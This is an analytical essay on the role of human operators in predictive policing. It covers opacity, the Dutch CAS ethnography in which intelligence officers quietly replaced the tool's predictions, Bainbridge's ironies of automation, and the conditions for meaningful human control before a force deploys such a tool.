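# Human operators in predictive policing as systems grow more complex and less transparent

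## Predictive policing tools and the people who operate them

Predictive policing uses data analysis to estimate where crime is likely, or which people or vehicles merit police attention. A tool's output may be a map square, a score, a ranking, an alert or a written summary. Someone has to interpret it, then send a patrol, visit an address, stop a car or take no action. An operator is anyone in the police who does part of that work, including the analyst or intelligence officer who interprets the output, the supervisor who passes it on and the patrol officer who acts on it.

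The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarises a two-day American workshop. The workshop's chair, the criminologist David Weisburd, said that predictive policing has no precise definition and that people often avoid the term even where it clearly fits. "Data-driven" and "dynamic" are common substitutes. Any count of the forces that use predictive policing therefore depends a good deal on what they call their software.

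### Places, people and patterns

Place-based tools estimate the risk of crime at particular locations and times, based on the finding that crime clusters in certain spots. The law professor Andrew Ferguson described to the workshop an early tool that borrowed its method from seismology, because similar offences tend to follow certain property crimes much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. The algorithm used the type, time and place of reported incidents to map the areas at elevated risk.

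Person-based tools estimate individuals' risk of becoming offenders or victims. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER gave people points for factors such as gang affiliation or an arrest with a handgun, and the police gave officers pictures and details of the highest scorers. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City Police Department told the workshop that person-based tools are rarer than place-based ones.

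Other tools search for patterns, such as those in a vehicle's movements. Cameras that read number plates have long alerted police when a car already on a list drives past. In *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, Wilding and Hymas reported on a British app called "find and profile". It uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, to pick out journeys that may be linked to "county lines" drug dealing, where gangs move drugs across the road network. So the suspicion comes from the software, rather than from an officer as it does with an ordinary alert.

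*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) recounts what Grace Knowles, an American driver, told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) about a traffic stop in 2025. Knowles said an officer stopped her on a road trip, complained that she had stayed too long in the left lane, and later mentioned "suspicious travel patterns". She said he doubted that she had been in New Orleans because his system showed no record of her car there. The account is hers alone, and the ACLU campaigns against this use of plate readers. Still, a missing camera record is weak evidence that a car was somewhere else, and the officer seems to have treated it as stronger evidence than it was.

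The consequences of a mistake depend on the type of tool. A wrong score or a wrongly flagged car brings a particular person into contact with police, while a wrong map square may only send a patrol to a quiet street. Place-based errors can also do harm, however. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the US National Institute of Justice, told the workshop that predictive algorithms had in practice fuelled hot-spot policing that too often over-polices communities and harms people of colour.

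### From a recorded crime to a patrol

Safer Streets' *scaling up* (2025), a post from a British project that maps public crime data, describes a calculation simple enough to follow step by step. It starts with crimes that somebody reported and the police recorded. In the public version of those records, locations are slightly altered, dates give only the month, and crimes are grouped into a dozen or so broad categories. Knife crime is not one of them, so the project's demonstration map uses "possession of weapons" as a proxy. The people who record offences and prepare the data therefore make many decisions before any model runs.

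The model divides the country into hexagons with 200-metre sides and counts the offences in each one over the past one, three and twelve months. It then ranks the hexagons. It assumes only that crime will keep concentrating where it has concentrated recently.

The next step is to set the threshold above which a hexagon counts as a hot spot. Safer Streets records the top 0.1% of hexagons for each period, then ranks places by how often they reach that group over three years. A government map with hexagons of about the same size divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million of them, so 0.1% would be roughly 1,500 places. Raising the threshold to 0.2% would add another 1,500 hot spots even if crime stayed the same. The data cannot determine the right threshold, so someone has to choose it, and the sensible basis is how many places the police can usefully attend to.

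Among the people who operate predictive policing tools, analysts see the most of how the tools work and can change the most. In Safer Streets' demonstration app, the *crime concentration explorer* (2025), a user can select the police force area, the type of crime, the size of the map units and the degree of concentration, and can view either three years together or a single month. The public data give only the month of an offence, so the user cannot find out the hour. An analyst inside a force may have a fuller record, but still depends on what colleagues wrote down.

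A supervisor usually sees a finished map, or an analyst's advice about it, and controls people and vehicles. The supervisor can send a patrol, ask for more analysis or decide that something else matters more that night. The patrol officer sees the least, only a place and a time, perhaps with a reason. That officer cannot alter the map but decides what to do on arrival. The sociologist Sarah Brayne told the workshop that officers in Operation LASER decided for themselves what to do when they met a high-scoring person, and that their responses varied widely. Whatever officers then record can enter the data for the next prediction, which is how a feedback loop starts.

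A case from Brixton, in south London, illustrates how much work is needed to turn a crime map into a decision. According to *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the UK government's plan to halve knife crime, the national mapping tool highlighted two hexagons with many knife offences. Police and local authorities then worked out that mobile phone robberies were the main driver, which streets and junctions mattered, and where people were hiding knives. Almost none of this information could have come from a count of offences per hexagon. The response included youth outreach, better cameras and the redesign of places where weapons had been hidden. However, the government is showcasing its own work and gives no crime figures for before and after.

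Number-plate analysis follows a similar chain, but the officer at the end sees even less. According to a notice on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, analysts turn the tool's results into intelligence packs that inform local police about possible stops and searches. An officer who receives a pack may learn which car to look for without seeing the other journeys the software compared it with.

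An operator may override the output, by rejecting or changing it, at any of these handovers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The base rate is how often an event happens overall, before anyone considers a prediction.

Base rates are easy to neglect even on a simple map. The government's plan calls it "stark" that all recorded knife crime in a year fell within less than 2.5% of the hexagons. But police in England and Wales record tens of thousands of knife offences a year, and there are nearly 1.5 million hexagons, so more than nine in ten hexagons would have been empty even if no two offences had happened in the same one. Knife crime does cluster, but a better measure would be how many offences fall in hexagons that have already had several. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) reports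 that the ACLU puts the share of scanned cars with any link to crime or wrongdoing at less than 1%. When a tool searches all traffic for suspicious journeys and so few of the cars it searches are linked to crime, even a low error rate will catch many innocent drivers.

### Three sources of opacity

A tool is opaque when the people who use it or are affected by it cannot find out why it gave an output. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Her distinction also applies fairly well to policing.

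One source of opacity is secrecy by companies or the state. A supplier may want to protect its product, and a police force may fear that drug dealers will plan their routes around a rule once they know it. Much of what the public knows about the "find and profile" app comes from documents that journalists obtained. Faculty, which helped develop the app, declined to comment to Wilding and Hymas on its role.

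Lack of technical training also makes these tools opaque. If a force published all of a tool's code, most of its officers would still not understand it. Safer Streets explains its method openly, but to judge whether a new hot spot is meaningful, a reader still needs to know what a rolling window is and why a one-month count varies more than a twelve-month count.

The remaining source of opacity is the model's scale and complexity. A machine-learning model may combine many variables, each with a small effect that depends on the others. Even developers with full access and ample training may be unable to find a short, accurate explanation of why it flagged one car and not another.

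Secrecy, lack of training and model complexity call for different remedies. Disclosure helps with secrecy, and staff can be taught the skills they lack, but neither makes a complex model simpler. Police forces can respond to complexity by using a simpler model, relying on approximate explanations, or judging the tool by testing its results. A force that buys a complex tool and gives its staff a day of training has addressed at most part of the problem.

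### Where the human stands

"Human in the loop" can describe quite different jobs. In the strict sense, a person must approve each output before anything happens. The analysts who prepare intelligence packs on vehicles come close to this, since local police learn about flagged cars through them.

A person may instead monitor the tool and have the power to intervene. For example, alerts might go straight to patrol cars while a control-room supervisor watches and can cancel one. Because an alert takes effect unless somebody stops it, a distracted or overloaded supervisor lets errors through. If the supervisor had to approve each alert first, distraction or overload would cause a backlog instead.

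People can also decide which crimes the tool covers, which data it uses and where the threshold lies, then review its performance after some weeks or months. Chief Constable Chris Todd, who chairs the national police data and analytics board, told Wilding and Hymas that an ethics panel oversees the number-plate pilot. Such a panel could narrow the tool's use or end it, but it is not in a position to catch a mistake about one driver on one evening.

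A force can fill all these positions at once, and with large systems it probably has to. British number plate cameras record more than 100 million vehicle locations a day. No one can review them all, so the person who "approves every output" sees only the vehicles that passed a threshold somebody else set. A person in any of these positions has control only if they have the information, skill, time and authority to change the result.

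### From hot-spot maps to platforms

Predictive policing is older than the software. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist and former police officer, recalled at the workshop that forty years ago a sergeant would send extra officers to places where crime seemed likely. Ratcliffe called this a rudimentary form of predictive policing and considers the newer algorithms an improvement, since nobody could inspect the sergeant's reasoning either. This is a fair point, although officers could at least ask the sergeant to explain the decision.

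Simple hot-spot maps replaced hunches with counts of past crimes, and an operator who doubts a count can look up the offences behind it. Statistical models then added many weighted variables, which left operators with no such list to check. One early "patrol management system" combined past crime with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and suggested how police could respond. Another treated a city as a set of interconnected risks and proposed changes to urban design as well as policing. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used people's affiliations, criminal records and police contacts to estimate who might commit or suffer gun violence. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), a place-based tool that they withdrew in December 2025, also belongs to this stage.

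More recently, prediction has begun to merge into general police software. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, suggested at the workshop that predictive tools may come "baked in" to programs that officers use every day, such as case management systems, even if their force never chose to adopt prediction. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026), British police plan to share far more intelligence between forces and are developing tools with the data company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse material from mobile phones. *Policing and AI*, a page by the research network SPRITE+, lists British pilots and applications ranging from hot-spot prediction to transcription and report writing.

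The operator's task changes when the software produces written summaries instead of scores or maps. An operator can ask what scale a score of 87 is on and can check a map against its key, but a fluent paragraph about a suspect or a street shows no threshold. The software has already selected some facts and dropped others, and to find out which, the operator must go back to the records that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

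### The British crime map

Britain is now trying to move from counting incidents to a national platform that combines several kinds of data. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the project on 15 August 2025 in the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The platform is meant to provide a detailed, interactive, real-time map of England and Wales that can "detect, track and predict" knife crime and give early warning of anti-social behaviour. It would use data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of earlier incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. The government put in an initial £4 million, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and wants the system fully operational by 2030.

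This project is separate from the hexagon map that pointed to Brixton, which the police already have. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had shared that map by April 2026 to guide patrols, cameras and knife-detecting arches in 27 police force areas, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*. The map is built on recorded knife offences. Its makers warn that they have not checked the location data with individual forces. They also warn that they left some hexagons with very few incidents off the published examples for data protection reasons, so a blank space there does not prove that nothing happened.

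The more ambitious map was still a plan in mid-2026. *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), an announcement published by Science & Technology in Policing on 14 April, says that a second phase "will develop" the AI-powered map. The programme is run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funding body. UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* page, last updated on 27 July 2026, still describes the integrated map as something to develop by 2030. The page reports £3.5 million for 27 projects across this challenge and another on violence against women and girls. The outputs it lists include a dashboard about safety in parks and a training tool for police, but no national map.

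UKRI's *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* treats data sharing as a central problem and promises projects to address it. If those projects succeed, the map will become harder to classify and to read. A hexagon could turn red because of offences committed there or because of data the system holds about people who live nearby, and an officer could not tell which from the colour alone.

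## Why the operator matters more when the tool is harder to understand

An officer who cannot tell why a hexagon on the map is red still has to decide whether to go there. The harder the tool is to understand, the more that decision depends on what the officer knows from other sources.

Suppose a police force ranks its streets by the number of burglaries in the past three months. If one street is too high on the list because somebody entered the same burglary twice, a clerk who has never visited it can find the duplicate in the crime records and correct it before a patrol sets off.

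Now suppose a model combines dozens of variables and the staff see only the finished map. The duplicate may still be in the data, but nobody can find it by following the calculation. People can notice the error only when the map conflicts with something they already know, such as that the houses are empty or that the burglar who worked the street is in prison. Checking now depends on someone who knows the area or the records, and that person may be the last one able to catch the mistake before it affects anybody.

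Someone also has to decide what the output means. When a street tops a list of burglary counts, the reason is obvious. A probability from a complex model comes without a reason, and the right response often depends on the reason. In the Dutch police, intelligence officers turn predictions into advice for managers. One officer in Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021) reasoned that if a map square was red because many crimes had happened there, the officer could suggest patrols. If it was red because the residents had money, the officer thought the police would do better to warn them and get them to improve their locks.

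Testing a tool's results over several months shows how often it is wrong, but not which of the squares it flags tonight are wrong, so the operator still has to judge each one.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the operator knows something relevant that the tool does not already take into account. An operator without such knowledge can only relay the tool's output, even if the role is formally important.

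### Thirty-one months with CAS

CAS, the Dutch police's place-based tool, offers a test of this argument. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva studied it ethnographically, with a researcher spending a long period among the people concerned and recording what they did. Their journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, and a chapter of Waardenburg's thesis describe the results.

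The fieldwork ran for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, and focused on the intelligence department of one police station in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing intelligence work and attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings. She also did 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers, and took on some of the intelligence work herself.

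CAS divided the country into squares with 125-metre sides. For each square, the data scientists assembled three years of history with a reference point every two weeks. At each point they recorded 47 predictive variables and whether the crime in question happened in the two-week period. Of these variables, 28 concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 concerned the population, such as the average house price or the number of one-parent households.

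The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that an event will happen. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The software estimates the weights from past data. Thresholds then determined which squares appeared on the map and how dark they were.

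This is a fairly basic model, as Waardenburg acknowledges, and its weights could have helped explain individual predictions. But the intelligence officers received only a map. The model was opaque to them at least as much because they lacked access and training as because of the mathematics.

The operators had previously searched police databases for colleagues who asked, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work and did little to prepare them for their new task. After a trial of CAS in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the Dutch police academy suggested that the operators adjust predictions to local events, add information about how the crimes usually happened, and explain why a crime was likely in a given place. The data scientists agreed, but assumed that the operators could do all this without knowing how the model worked.

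### Passing on, interpreting and replacing predictions

At first the intelligence officers only passed the predictions on, a role that Waardenburg calls "messenger". The police managers did not want to use CAS themselves and asked for a weekly overview instead. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." To produce the overview, an officer had to make 168 selections from a drop-down menu, one for each four-hour block of the week for each of four types of crime, and type the predictions into a document.

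The overview contained an average of 28 timeframes and 56 locations. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might turn out to be right, and one of them assumed the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers didn't know, and they found the lists too long and vague to use. For a while nobody interpreted the output, partly because the officers thought someone else could.

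The officers then became "interpreters". They asked the data scientists for a tool to show the reasons for each prediction. The data scientists said the model's reasoning was too complex for this and explained which variables it used, but a list of 47 variables does not show which of them turned a particular square red.

Police records were more useful. By reading old crime reports, the officers worked out why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They also noticed that it predicted car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed. When one officer emailed the data scientists about this, the lead developer replied that "it really was a parking area." The study does not establish who was right. But if developers can dismiss an operator's objection by email, the last check does little to correct the tool.

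The officers had more success with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what was going on at those locations. They also learned that managers wanted as little text as possible, so they cut the overview from an average of 28 predicted timeframes to five, and from 56 locations to two. They added details to what remained, such as outdated locks, student housing or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners.

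Operators who cut 56 locations to two influence where patrols go at least as much as CAS does, so it matters how they chose. For instance, they deleted burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries in the previous week. CAS already took into account the number of burglaries in the last two weeks and the time since the last one, so the officers were giving recent burglaries extra weight and discarding the predictions that would have given managers new information.

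Some choices had little to do with risk. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes two intelligence officers deciding between two familiar burglary hotspots and two that had never come up before. They chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places and stop taking the predictions seriously. That may have been good management, but a patrol officer who saw the resulting slide would have assumed that burglary was most likely in those places.

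The Dutch police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. But after a manager told the intelligence officers that the predictions would make more sense if they "dared to add suspects", they also began to attach the names of people who had been criminally active in the area. A review of the software alone would have missed that the output of this place-based tool could direct attention to a particular person by the time it reached a briefing.

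In the last phase, which Waardenburg calls "curator", the officers replaced the predictions with their own analysis. They asked their local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that stored and coded police reports and displayed patterns in past crimes. The tool made no predictions, but the officers could trace every figure back to its source. They now consulted CAS afterwards, and one officer explained that they would already see the problem and then check that CAS supported their judgement. Used this way, CAS could make the officers more confident but was unlikely to change their minds.

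The police managers did not know about the replacement. The head of intelligence told the department to keep such choices away from managers, who just needed a clear recommendation. The intelligence officers now presented a single slide with brief advice and no source. Managers often looked at their phones during the presentation, then usually allocated police as the slide advised. An intelligence officer said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore," but one manager still credited CAS with giving direction to police work.

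### Influence that nobody could see

The Dutch case supports the argument that opacity makes operators more important. The intelligence officers started as clerks and ended up with a regular place at management meetings. They rose because the managers could not interpret CAS, the data scientists would not explain it in terms the police could use, and somebody had to turn a map into a decision. The proverb in the article's title fits the officers because they rose without mastering CAS and needed to see only a little more than everyone else.

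The same process hid the officers' judgement from the managers who relied on it. A manager who thinks advice comes from a statistical model will ask different questions from one who knows it comes from a colleague with a spreadsheet, or will ask none. The managers did not know there were two sources, so they could not compare the officers' record with that of CAS. They might well have approved of the change, but they had no chance to consider it.

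An episode in *Hotspots and Blind Spots* shows how this affected patrol officers. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, such as disorderly behaviour, and an intelligence officer searched the police databases and added a suspect to the briefing slide. Several patrol officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the officers accepted this.

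Their objection was the kind of check that the argument calls for, since they knew the suspect. It failed because the slide carried more authority than it deserved. Waardenburg and colleagues found that patrol officers were impressed by the complexity of CAS and doubted that they were clever enough to question it. But the name on the slide had come from a colleague's database search, which they could have questioned.

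Opacity probably explains only part of the intelligence officers' rise. The managers kept following the officers' advice even after the officers had switched to a spreadsheet that was much easier to check. By then the managers' lack of interest mattered more than the difficulty of the model. The organisation also contributed, because the data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. In a force where these groups worked side by side, the officers might have had less opportunity and less reason to replace the tool.

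Other hidden choices came before the map reached the station. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of the Netherlands Police, found that data professionals also exercise discretion. They were aware of public values, but used various arguments to play down their responsibility or distance themselves from it. A manager who received one slide was therefore relying on unmentioned choices by at least two groups.

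### How far one police station can take the argument

A single department of about 15 people cannot show how common any of this is, but there is some sign that it was not unique. Waardenburg also attended 14 regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and towards the end of the fieldwork she heard them agree that they needed to replace the predictions. They may not all have done so in practice.

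Other police forces may organise the work so that operators lose influence. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021) uses predictive policing in Berlin to describe an organisation in which algorithms automate work that had relied on professionals' judgement. If a force expects staff to follow the output and leaves them little room to interpret it, a more opaque tool could weaken their position. The argument that opacity makes operators matter more therefore applies only where they already have some freedom.

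The study also cannot establish whether the officers' judgement was better than CAS. While they were acting as interpreters, the station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. The fall has several other possible causes, including, as Waardenburg points out, a shift by criminals towards cybercrime. Even if the predictions helped, the managers had been acting on a heavily edited selection of them, so nobody can tell from the burglary figures whether the model, the editing or neither caused the fall.

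A study of one station can reveal a mechanism in detail, especially with fieldwork this long. A survey of managers in 2019 might have found satisfied users of CAS. Only someone sitting with the intelligence officers would have discovered that the officers had stopped using it for their recommendations. This happened even with a logistic regression. Waardenburg expects more advanced and more opaque models to have larger effects, which is plausible, though her study has no such model to compare.

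### The hard cases and the lost practice

The idea that automation makes people more important long predates predictive policing. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore keep the unusual and difficult cases but lose the routine work that would have given them practice for them.

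The loss of practice matters because operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they can recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not have the same effect. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

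Watching the machine is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cited experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happened. She observed that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Dutch intelligence officers' first weekly overviews were this kind of log, and copying out 28 timeframes taught them very little about burglary.

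*The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* applies the same concern to American policing. The article argues that software is beginning to take over the recognition of suspicious behaviour, perhaps the skill people most associate with the police. An officer who has always learned from a screen which street or car to watch may never learn to judge independently what is unusual. American courts often defer to officers' judgement because they believe officers have specialised training and experience, so the loss of skill would also weaken the case for deference. The article is a forecast and does not measure any officer's skills before and after automation.

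The intelligence officers who worked with CAS became more skilled, mainly because the tool frustrated them. When the data scientists could not give them reasons, they read crime reports, coded them and questioned patrol officers. If CAS had come with fluent explanations, they might have learned less. Bainbridge raised a similar possibility about displays so easy to read that the operator does not have to think.

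The trend was less encouraging among patrol officers. Local officers responsible for particular neighbourhoods used to draw up the job lists that guided the station's work. As predictive policing took hold, managers came to see these lists as messy and took over the task, relying mainly on the intelligence officers. One patrol officer told Waardenburg and colleagues that a local officer was "somehow subjective" and that the data might show something quite different. This shows that local officers had lost standing, though not yet that they had lost skill. But they will have less reason to keep their local knowledge up to date if they no longer use it to plan the week's work.

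Police officers get poorer feedback than plant operators, but they sometimes have more time to think. Plant operators often find out within seconds or minutes whether they made the right adjustment. If a patrol goes to a red square and nothing happens, either the patrol deterred a burglar or nobody was planning a burglary, and the officers cannot easily tell which, so they learn less from practice. However, CAS produced a weekly map, which left days to think about it. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but an officer who receives an alert about a moving car is under that pressure.

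### Responsible for what nobody can check

The argument that human judgement matters more when a tool is opaque faces an awkward objection. Operators have more to answer for when they use such a tool, but it gives them less of the information they need to judge well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if a computer makes the decisions on the grounds that human judgement is not good enough, a human has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept.

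Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, raises a similar objection to police use of AI. "Agnotology" is the study of how people and institutions produce ignorance. Vagle argues that users who cannot see inside a tool are especially likely to defer to it, cannot trace its errors, and can then blame it for mistakes. On this view, a tool's opacity does not make the operator an important safeguard, though the police can present the operator as one until something goes wrong.

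Vagle's main example is Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody before a judge dismissed the charges. She had never been to North Dakota, and had proof that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

The case is a serious warning about deference, but the police could have discovered the mistake without understanding the software by finding out where Lipps had been. Evidence of her whereabouts was independent of the algorithm, and Vagle says an investigation before the arrest would readily have found it. An operator can often catch an error in an opaque tool without being able to explain it, provided that independent evidence exists and someone has the time and the duty to look for it.

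This reply is weaker for predictive policing than for facial recognition. The bank fraud had already happened, so evidence that Lipps was elsewhere could disprove the match. A prediction about future crime can't be checked that way. An operator can check some of its premises, such as whether cars can park in the square, whether the houses are occupied or whether a known burglar is in prison. But if CAS gives a square a slightly higher probability than its neighbour, no fact available beforehand will prove it wrong, and neither will a single day without crime. Operators can be a reasonable last check against absurd predictions, but they are a poor check against plausible predictions that are slightly wrong, and a biased tool could produce many of those.

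Another approach is to make the operator's monitoring task possible. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. She also recommended regular hands-on practice or time on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to intervene. Police analysts could similarly assess an area themselves from time to time before looking at the software's assessment.

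The Dutch officers arrived at part of this solution themselves when they switched to a tool they could understand, although it only described past crimes. The ethnography did not measure how much better CAS was at predicting, so it is unclear whether they gave up anything valuable. Efficiency was only part of what they wanted. They also had to justify a recommendation, at least to themselves, and a prediction they could not explain was of little use for this.

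*The ironies of human factors* (2025) offers a more optimistic response to Bainbridge. It criticises the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, and argues that this variation is an asset without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. For example, the intelligence officers improvised when they interviewed patrol officers and cut the list to two locations, and the managers would probably have kept ignoring CAS if they hadn't. But the same freedom allowed the intelligence officers to add suspects and conceal the source of their advice. Variation is useful to an organisation that can see it and learn from it, but the Dutch managers could do neither.

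Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on intermediaries, through regulation and close monitoring, so that they translate predictions rather than replace them. This would have made the officers' work easier to supervise, but it might also have obliged them to pass on predictions that they had good reason to distrust. A less restrictive rule would let them replace a prediction as long as they said so. With one extra line on the slide, the managers would have known whether the advice came from CAS or from the department's own analysis.

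Isabelle Donatz-Fest studied efforts to use algorithms responsibly in the Netherlands Police and found that the usual bureaucratic response of adding rules, procedures and positions can both help and hinder. The police had adapted the position of intelligence officer to make the CAS algorithm usable. It did so, but it also gave managers a reason to stop asking how the advice came about.

The objection does succeed against one version of the argument. Outcomes depend more on operators when a tool is opaque, but operators do not therefore deserve more of the blame when things go wrong. A patrol officer who sees only a red square, with no reasons, no time and a commander who overrules objections, greatly affects the person who gets stopped but has very little control over the prediction. Much of the responsibility then belongs to the people who chose the tool and decided what the officer could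 see.

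## Deciding before deployment whether people can control the tool

A police force considering a predictive tool can adopt it, require changes first or refuse it. This choice also determines most of what an operator will later be able to see and do, so it deserves more care than it has often received. Robinson and Koepke (2016), in *Stuck in a Pattern*, surveyed the 50 largest American police forces and found that at least 20 had used a predictive system and another 11 were exploring one. They found no apparent policy governing the use of these systems in the overwhelming majority of cases.

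### What control would mean

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built a theory around it with two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on using the theory in AI development, applies both conditions to the combination of people and software. Tracking requires this combination to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

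Tracking concerns what would happen if the reasons for a patrol changed. Suppose the police patrol a street every evening mainly because one man keeps burgling it, and he then goes to prison. The system passes this test if an analyst can take the street off the patrol list, even if the software has no data on the arrest. It fails if the patrols go on for three months because the model still counts the old burglaries and nobody is allowed to edit the list.

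Deciding whose reasons count is harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as an intention to do something now, from more distant ones. A sergeant may want a car on a particular corner at ten o'clock, while the force wants less burglary without harassing the people who live there. A tool can help the sergeant while undermining the force's aim. The paper also describes an argument that the relevant reasons are those people ought to act on, rather than those that happen to motivate them. By that standard, a tool that does exactly what a prejudiced commander wants is not under meaningful human control.

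Tracing would have been a problem for CAS, because the people who understood the model rarely met those who understood the police work. If one person must have both kinds of understanding, CAS probably failed the tracing condition. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, refers to the understanding of "some relevant humans", and a team might satisfy that wording together if its members talk to each other. In the paper's summary of tracking, a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. This requirement is the most useful part for a purchasing decision, because a force that cannot demonstrate its control has no good grounds for claiming it.

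### Conditions a force can check

The force needs to state a purpose narrow enough that the tool could fail to achieve it. "Reducing crime" is too broad because any product will fit it. A better purpose would be to use spare patrol time to reduce burglary in two named districts, with a review after six months.

A police force should decide what it wants a tool to do before choosing one, because different products lead to different kinds of policing. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* contrasts PredPol, a commercial tool that forecasts from the type, place and time of past crimes, with Risk Terrain Modeling, which also uses features of a place that make crime easier. A forecast of where and when crime will happen leads naturally to a patrol, whereas a link between car theft and poor street lighting suggests fixing the lights. The stage at which the force uses the forecast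 also matters, because commanders are more likely to burden minority communities that already receive too much police attention if they use it to decide which districts get more officers than if they use it only to choose streets within districts they have already selected.

Operators then need information about each output: the main reasons for it, the date of the data and any known gaps. They also need training, and watching them work through some outputs tests that training far better than an attendance sheet does. Finally, they need enough time. For example, an analyst with two hours to review the 56 locations in a typical CAS overview would have had just over two minutes for each, enough to glance at a map but not to read old crime reports. The force would have to shorten the list or pay for more analysts.

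An operator also needs the authority to reject an output without first proving it wrong. One way to test this is to ask managers what would happen to an analyst who rejected a prediction if a burglary followed. If the analyst would face a disciplinary inquiry, operators have this authority formally but not in practice.

Finally, the force needs a way to plan patrols without the software. Marciniak warns in *Infrastructure shortcuts* that a police force that automates its crime analysis may no longer know its own data well enough to rethink its approach. If a force pays for the software by cutting analysts' posts, it may have nobody left who can do the planning, and the right to refuse an output will be of little use.

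### Why a rule requiring oversight is not enough

Many governments have tried to secure this kind of control by requiring it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

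Green argues that most of the evidence shows that people do these things badly, even when they have permission to do them. The policies make matters worse because officials who believe in the safeguard approve tools that they would otherwise have questioned. Blame also shifts to the people who use the tools. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

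A 2016 court case shows how hard it is to define the purpose of a human safeguard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's worries about their errors still apply. A police force that promises its map will "only inform" officers faces the same problem, so it should say which decisions it expects the map to change and why the new decisions will be better.

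Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify the tool in writing before using it, and an elected body or the public would have to approve. The justification would cover how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would also have to show through experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that its staff can oversee the tool as proposed. As an example of the approval stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

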